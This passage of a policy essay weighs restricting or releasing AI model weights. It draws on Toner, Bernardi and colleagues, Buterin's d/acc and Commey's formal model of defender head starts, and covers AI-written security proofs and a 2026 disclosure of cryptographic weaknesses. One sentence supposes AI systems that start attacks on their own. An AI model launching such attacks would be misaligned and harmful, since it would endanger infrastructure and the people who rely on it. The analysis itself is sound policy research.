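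Her reason is that such a policy has to restrict a fixed level of ability. A government that only wants to control the most advanced models can watch a few enormous computing clusters. But to stop anyone from having a model that can help a beginner attack a power grid, a government has to watch more people each year as such models get cheaper to build. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium. Eventually, inspectors would have to investigate anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

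She would use the buffer for large public projects, such as preparing the operators of critical infrastructure for AI-driven attacks and building the newest models' abilities into widely used defensive software. Governments can lengthen the buffer by delaying open releases for a limited time or by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier. If tests give six months' warning before an ability appears, and open models match it four months afterward, defenders have ten months. That is long enough for a hospital to retrain its staff, but not for a government to build a reserve of respirators if that takes a year or two. Delaying the open release by another year would probably give the government enough time.

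AI companies tried to create and use such a buffer in 2026. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks (Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). They hoped that using this "defenders' window" decisively could make the digital world much more secure (Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve*, 2026). Days later, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cyber ability and that only trusted testers would get its strongest cyber functions at first (Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026).

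In July, the White House had also announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that checks AI-found vulnerabilities and sends them to government and infrastructure defenders. The announcement gave no figures for flaws repaired as a result. Like Project Glasswing, these efforts are better evidence that defenders can find flaws early than that they can install protection in time.

Toner doubts that adaptation would be enough if AI advanced so fast that several new threats arrived at once. A new technique could also suddenly improve the hacking ability of models people have already downloaded, which would leave no buffer. She applies the argument only to human misuse, because people have little experience of adapting to machines more capable than themselves. Even if she is right about misuse, AI systems that start attacks on their own could still mean that the world can tolerate little proliferation.

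### Avoid, defend, remedy

Bernardi and colleagues define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from AI without changing which AI abilities exist or who has them. People can adapt by making harmful use less likely, stopping it from succeeding, or limiting the damage afterward. The table applies these three approaches to attacks on infrastructure.

| Measure | Example | What it reduces |
|---|---|---|
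| Avoid | Agreements between countries to prosecute attackers | Attempt rate |
| Defend | AI that helps block intrusions | Breach probability |
| Remedy | Spare equipment and rapid repair plans | Damage from a successful attack |

If each of the three kinds of measure halves the quantity it targets, the expected damage falls to an eighth. The tolerable number rises only fourfold, because it depends on how often catastrophes happen, not on how bad they are. It would rise further if faster repairs kept some attacks from becoming catastrophes. A country with spare transformers, for example, might shorten a blackout from several months to a few days.

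Bernardi and colleagues cite road safety as a successful case of adaptation. Speed limits and safety campaigns helped reduce pedestrian deaths in the United Kingdom without a ban on cars. The example supports their view that adaptation usually takes deliberate effort, but the UK had decades to learn from accidents that each killed a few people.

In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin proposed improving defenses faster, an approach he calls "d/acc", short for defensive acceleration. He wants people to put more effort into technologies that protect without giving anyone power over others, such as secure software, clean indoor air and tools for checking claims. In a 2025 follow-up, he also proposed having the ability, in an emergency, to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two while defenders catch up.

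Supporters of a government monopoly reply that this would fail if many people had AI that could design cheap weapons of mass destruction. Like their case for a monopoly, this objection holds only if at least one such weapon has no affordable defense. More investment can make effective defenses, such as filters and software fixes, available sooner. The emergency measure would also hinder defensive research, which uses the same computers.

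### Whom a restriction slows down

A delay can also hurt defenders. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Daniel Commey compares four ways to handle a finished model. The developer can keep control of it, give selected defenders a head start before publishing the weights, publish the weights immediately with safeguards, or publish them with few restrictions.

When access is restricted, defenders without it look for a substitute, just as sophisticated attackers do. In Commey's illustrative baseline, defenders take 1.43 years on average to find one, compared with 1.05 for attackers. After one year, 61 percent of attackers and 50 percent of defenders would have a substitute, so immediate publication would have raised access by 39 percentage points among attackers and 50 among defenders. Restriction slows defenders more than attackers whenever attackers find substitutes faster, which is plausible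 when the attacker is a foreign intelligence agency and the defender is a small hospital.

This does not make release the better policy, because restriction can still stop most opportunistic attackers. Release can also favor attackers. If attackers found substitutes at a rate of 0.2 a year and defenders at 1.5, release would add 3.7 times as much expected capability for attackers as for defenders after one year.

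In a simplified version of the model, there can be a threshold speed of substitution above which release does better than control. To find it, suppose first that sophisticated attackers could never get a substitute. Let L be society's net loss from releasing the model in that case, and H the total harm those attackers would do if they had it from the start. As their access to substitutes improves, restriction prevents less of that harm. Release does better once a share L/H of it would happen anyway. Let θ = L/H, and let ρ be the yearly rate at which the model discounts future harm. The threshold is

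a* = ρθ / (1 − θ)

Suppose L is 6, H is 10 and ρ is 0.35. The threshold is then 0.525 a year, or an average wait of 1.9 years. Release is better if attackers could get a substitute sooner than that, and control is better if they would need longer. If L were 8, the threshold wait would fall to about nine months. When L is at least as large as H, control is always better, so there is no threshold. L can be that large if release would enable a great deal of opportunistic misuse or cause large, irreversible losses. If L is negative, release is better however slowly attackers find substitutes.

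Commey also found the best policy for 2,048 combinations of inputs. Publishing with safeguards did best in 44 percent of them, a head start for defenders in 31 percent, continued control in 18 percent and publishing with few restrictions in 7 percent. These shares depend on the input ranges Commey chose, so they are not probabilities. Continued control did best in 32 percent of combinations with wider ranges and 8 percent with narrower ones.

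### Whether defenders finish in time

A head start works only if defenders install protection before attackers get an equivalent model and before the public release. Let m be the yearly rate at which the selected defenders finish installing it, a the yearly rate at which attackers get an equivalent model, and t the length of the head start in years. Assume both rates are constant and the two groups act independently.

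The chance that defenders finish in a very short interval dx around time x is me^(−mx) dx. The chance that attackers still have no substitute at that time is e^(−ax). Multiplying the two and integrating from x = 0 to x = t gives the chance that the head start succeeds:

m / (m + a) × (1 − e^(−(m + a)t))

The first factor is the chance that defenders beat attackers without a deadline, and the second adjusts for the public release. With m = 2, a = 0.95 and a six-month head start, the chance is about 52 percent. The table changes one input at a time.

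| Change | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| None | 52% |
| Attackers half as fast | 57% |
| Head start of one year | 64% |
| No public release at all | 68% |
| Defenders twice as fast | 74% |

Making defenders twice as fast helps more than postponing the public release forever, because attackers may find a substitute in the meantime. This favors paying for repairs and installation as well as access to the model. At their 2026 pace, volunteer maintainers would need almost four years to patch all the flaws Anthropic had reported to them, so the average flaw would remain unpatched for about two years. At that rate, m = 0.5 and the chance of finishing within the half year is 18 percent.

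None of these inputs was measured. Commey uses m = 2.5 in his baseline, which would give 60 percent, but he presents the baseline values as illustrative assumptions. The formula also treats defense as either finished or not, when in practice some hospitals would be safe within weeks and others would remain exposed for years. Finally, the formula leaves out leaks from the selected defenders, and a head start with hundreds of participants could give attackers the model sooner.

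### Lasting gains and sudden losses

Some defensive gains should last even as attackers' AI improves. For example, in October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) compares this with seL4, an operating system kernel that took 20 person-years to verify.

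Testing can show that an attack fails on the inputs someone tried. A proof covers every input within its limits, including ones no attacker has thought of yet, so attackers gain nothing there from a better search program. One of the proofs shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, but it does not cover larger inputs or other kinds of failure. Developers also have to repeat the proof when they change the code, though AI should make that much easier than it used to be.

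Defenses can also weaken suddenly. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced jointly that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they are as old as the methods themselves. The companies did not name the affected methods or publish their techniques, and they see no immediate threat to the public.

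A flaw of this kind affects every system that relies on the same mathematics, however carefully its owner has configured it. Cryptographers already have replacements in the "post-quantum" standards, which they designed to resist future quantum computers. These standards rely on different mathematical problems that do not share the weaknesses. NIST (2026), the US agency that sets the standards, remains confident in them and wants organizations to switch much faster. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish switching in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

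Most organizations will probably take longer. *US government lagging in transition to post-quantum encryption, GAO finds* (Geller, 2026) reports that US government auditors had already found in October that federal agencies were behind schedule. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) describes deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important federal systems and 2035 for the full transition, while *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) gives 2030 for the full transition. On either schedule, some agencies could use the old encryption methods for years after the warning.

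The National Security Agency also warned that adversaries are already storing encrypted data to read later. An organization that installs the new standards in 2028 protects its messages from then on, but not copies adversaries made in 2026. Some older equipment cannot support the new standards, so its owners will have to replace it.

The replacements are not certain to be secure either. Shortly before the joint statement, Anthropic released unrelated results that weaken the mathematical case for two of the new standards. The attack they describe is not practical, but Otto quotes the company as "somewhat less confident" in the standards' mathematics over the long run. In July, Anthropic had reported that Claude Mythos Preview helped find a serious weakness in HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature method, though this did not affect any system in use. Security officials therefore want organizations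 to build systems whose cryptography they can replace again.

Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green's argument from July that there could hardly be a better time for AI to get good at breaking codes, because the world is already choosing new ones. AI can expose weak candidates before everyone depends on them. Green's argument fails if AI undermines all the hard problems that such codes rely on, and nobody can rule that out in advance. So far the December case supports his argument, since defenders apparently learned of the weaknesses first and had a fix to install.

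A sudden loss of defenses can undo years of steady progress. In the example with two rates, the world has 1,600 uncontrolled systems after four years and can tolerate 4,000. If a discovery then cuts the tolerable number by three quarters, to 1,000, the world is immediately over the limit, more than two and a half years earlier than under the steady trends. Installing replacement defenses could restore the old limit, but people would be in danger until then. A government that wants to be ready for such a loss should allow only 1,000 systems when its best estimate of the limit is 4,000.

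### Why progress may not last

Some defensive work also helps attackers. Tests on Firefox showed that an open model could turn a published fix into an exploit before users received the fix. Announcing a weakness in cryptography tells others there is something to find, which may be why Anthropic and OpenAI withheld even the exact timing of their discoveries. Both companies also plan stronger safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography, but those safeguards will not apply to a future open model. Proofs, air filters and spare transformers are safer defenses to share because an attacker learns little from them.

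Nobody can recall released weights, so a government that cut its limit from 4,000 systems to 1,000 after a defense weakened could not retrieve the other 3,000. A developer can much more easily withdraw access to a model on its own servers, and licensed copies on guarded machines fall somewhere in between. These two options could give more defenders access while researchers learn whether the defense works, but they do little for people who need privacy from the developer.

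New dangerous abilities can also put defenders behind again. If defenders have 10 months before an ability becomes widely available but need 18 months to adapt, they are exposed for eight months. If one such ability appears each year, they are exposed for eight months of every year. If one appears every six months, they are always exposed to at least one, even though they eventually adapt to each. The proofs and the switch to new cryptography would also do little to protect against biological threats, which could still determine how much proliferation is tolerable overall.

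### What to measure before loosening a control

Commey lists six unmeasured quantities that his model needs. They include how long attackers and defenders take to get substitutes, how long it takes to turn access into working protection, and how much harm would come from attackers whom only a public release would enable. Some of these could in principle be measured, and so could the margin needed for sudden losses.

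| Quantity | Possible measurement | Evidence in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers' access without a release | Records of thefts, copying and use of rival models | Mostly test scores of open models |
| Defenders' speed | Share of exposed machines with working protection each week | Many dates for fixes, few for installation |
| New attackers after a release | Misuse before and after comparable releases | Scattered incidents |
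| Breach probability | Authorized attacks on a random sample of hospitals and utilities | Exercises and known break-ins |
| Largest sudden loss | Searches for weaknesses with unreleased models | A few discoveries, with some details secret |

Authorized attacks would be especially useful because they test installed defenses. Suppose testers using a new model break into 20 percent of a random sample of utilities in January and 5 percent in December. If the attempt rate has not changed, the tolerable number for attacks of that kind has quadrupled. The testers should use the strongest model that attackers could soon have and repeat the test when a better one appears.

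The attempt rate for catastrophic attacks is much harder to measure because such attempts are rare. Without that rate, even good measurements of defense can show only how much the tolerable number has changed, not what it is. But a test that shows no improvement in defense is still a reason to delay loosening controls.

Commey also proposes that developers state before a release what would reopen the decision, such as new foreign weights, a sharp fall in the cost of running a model, or a failure to deploy promised defenses. Once the developer's weights were public, such a review could change only the next release and the effort put into defense.
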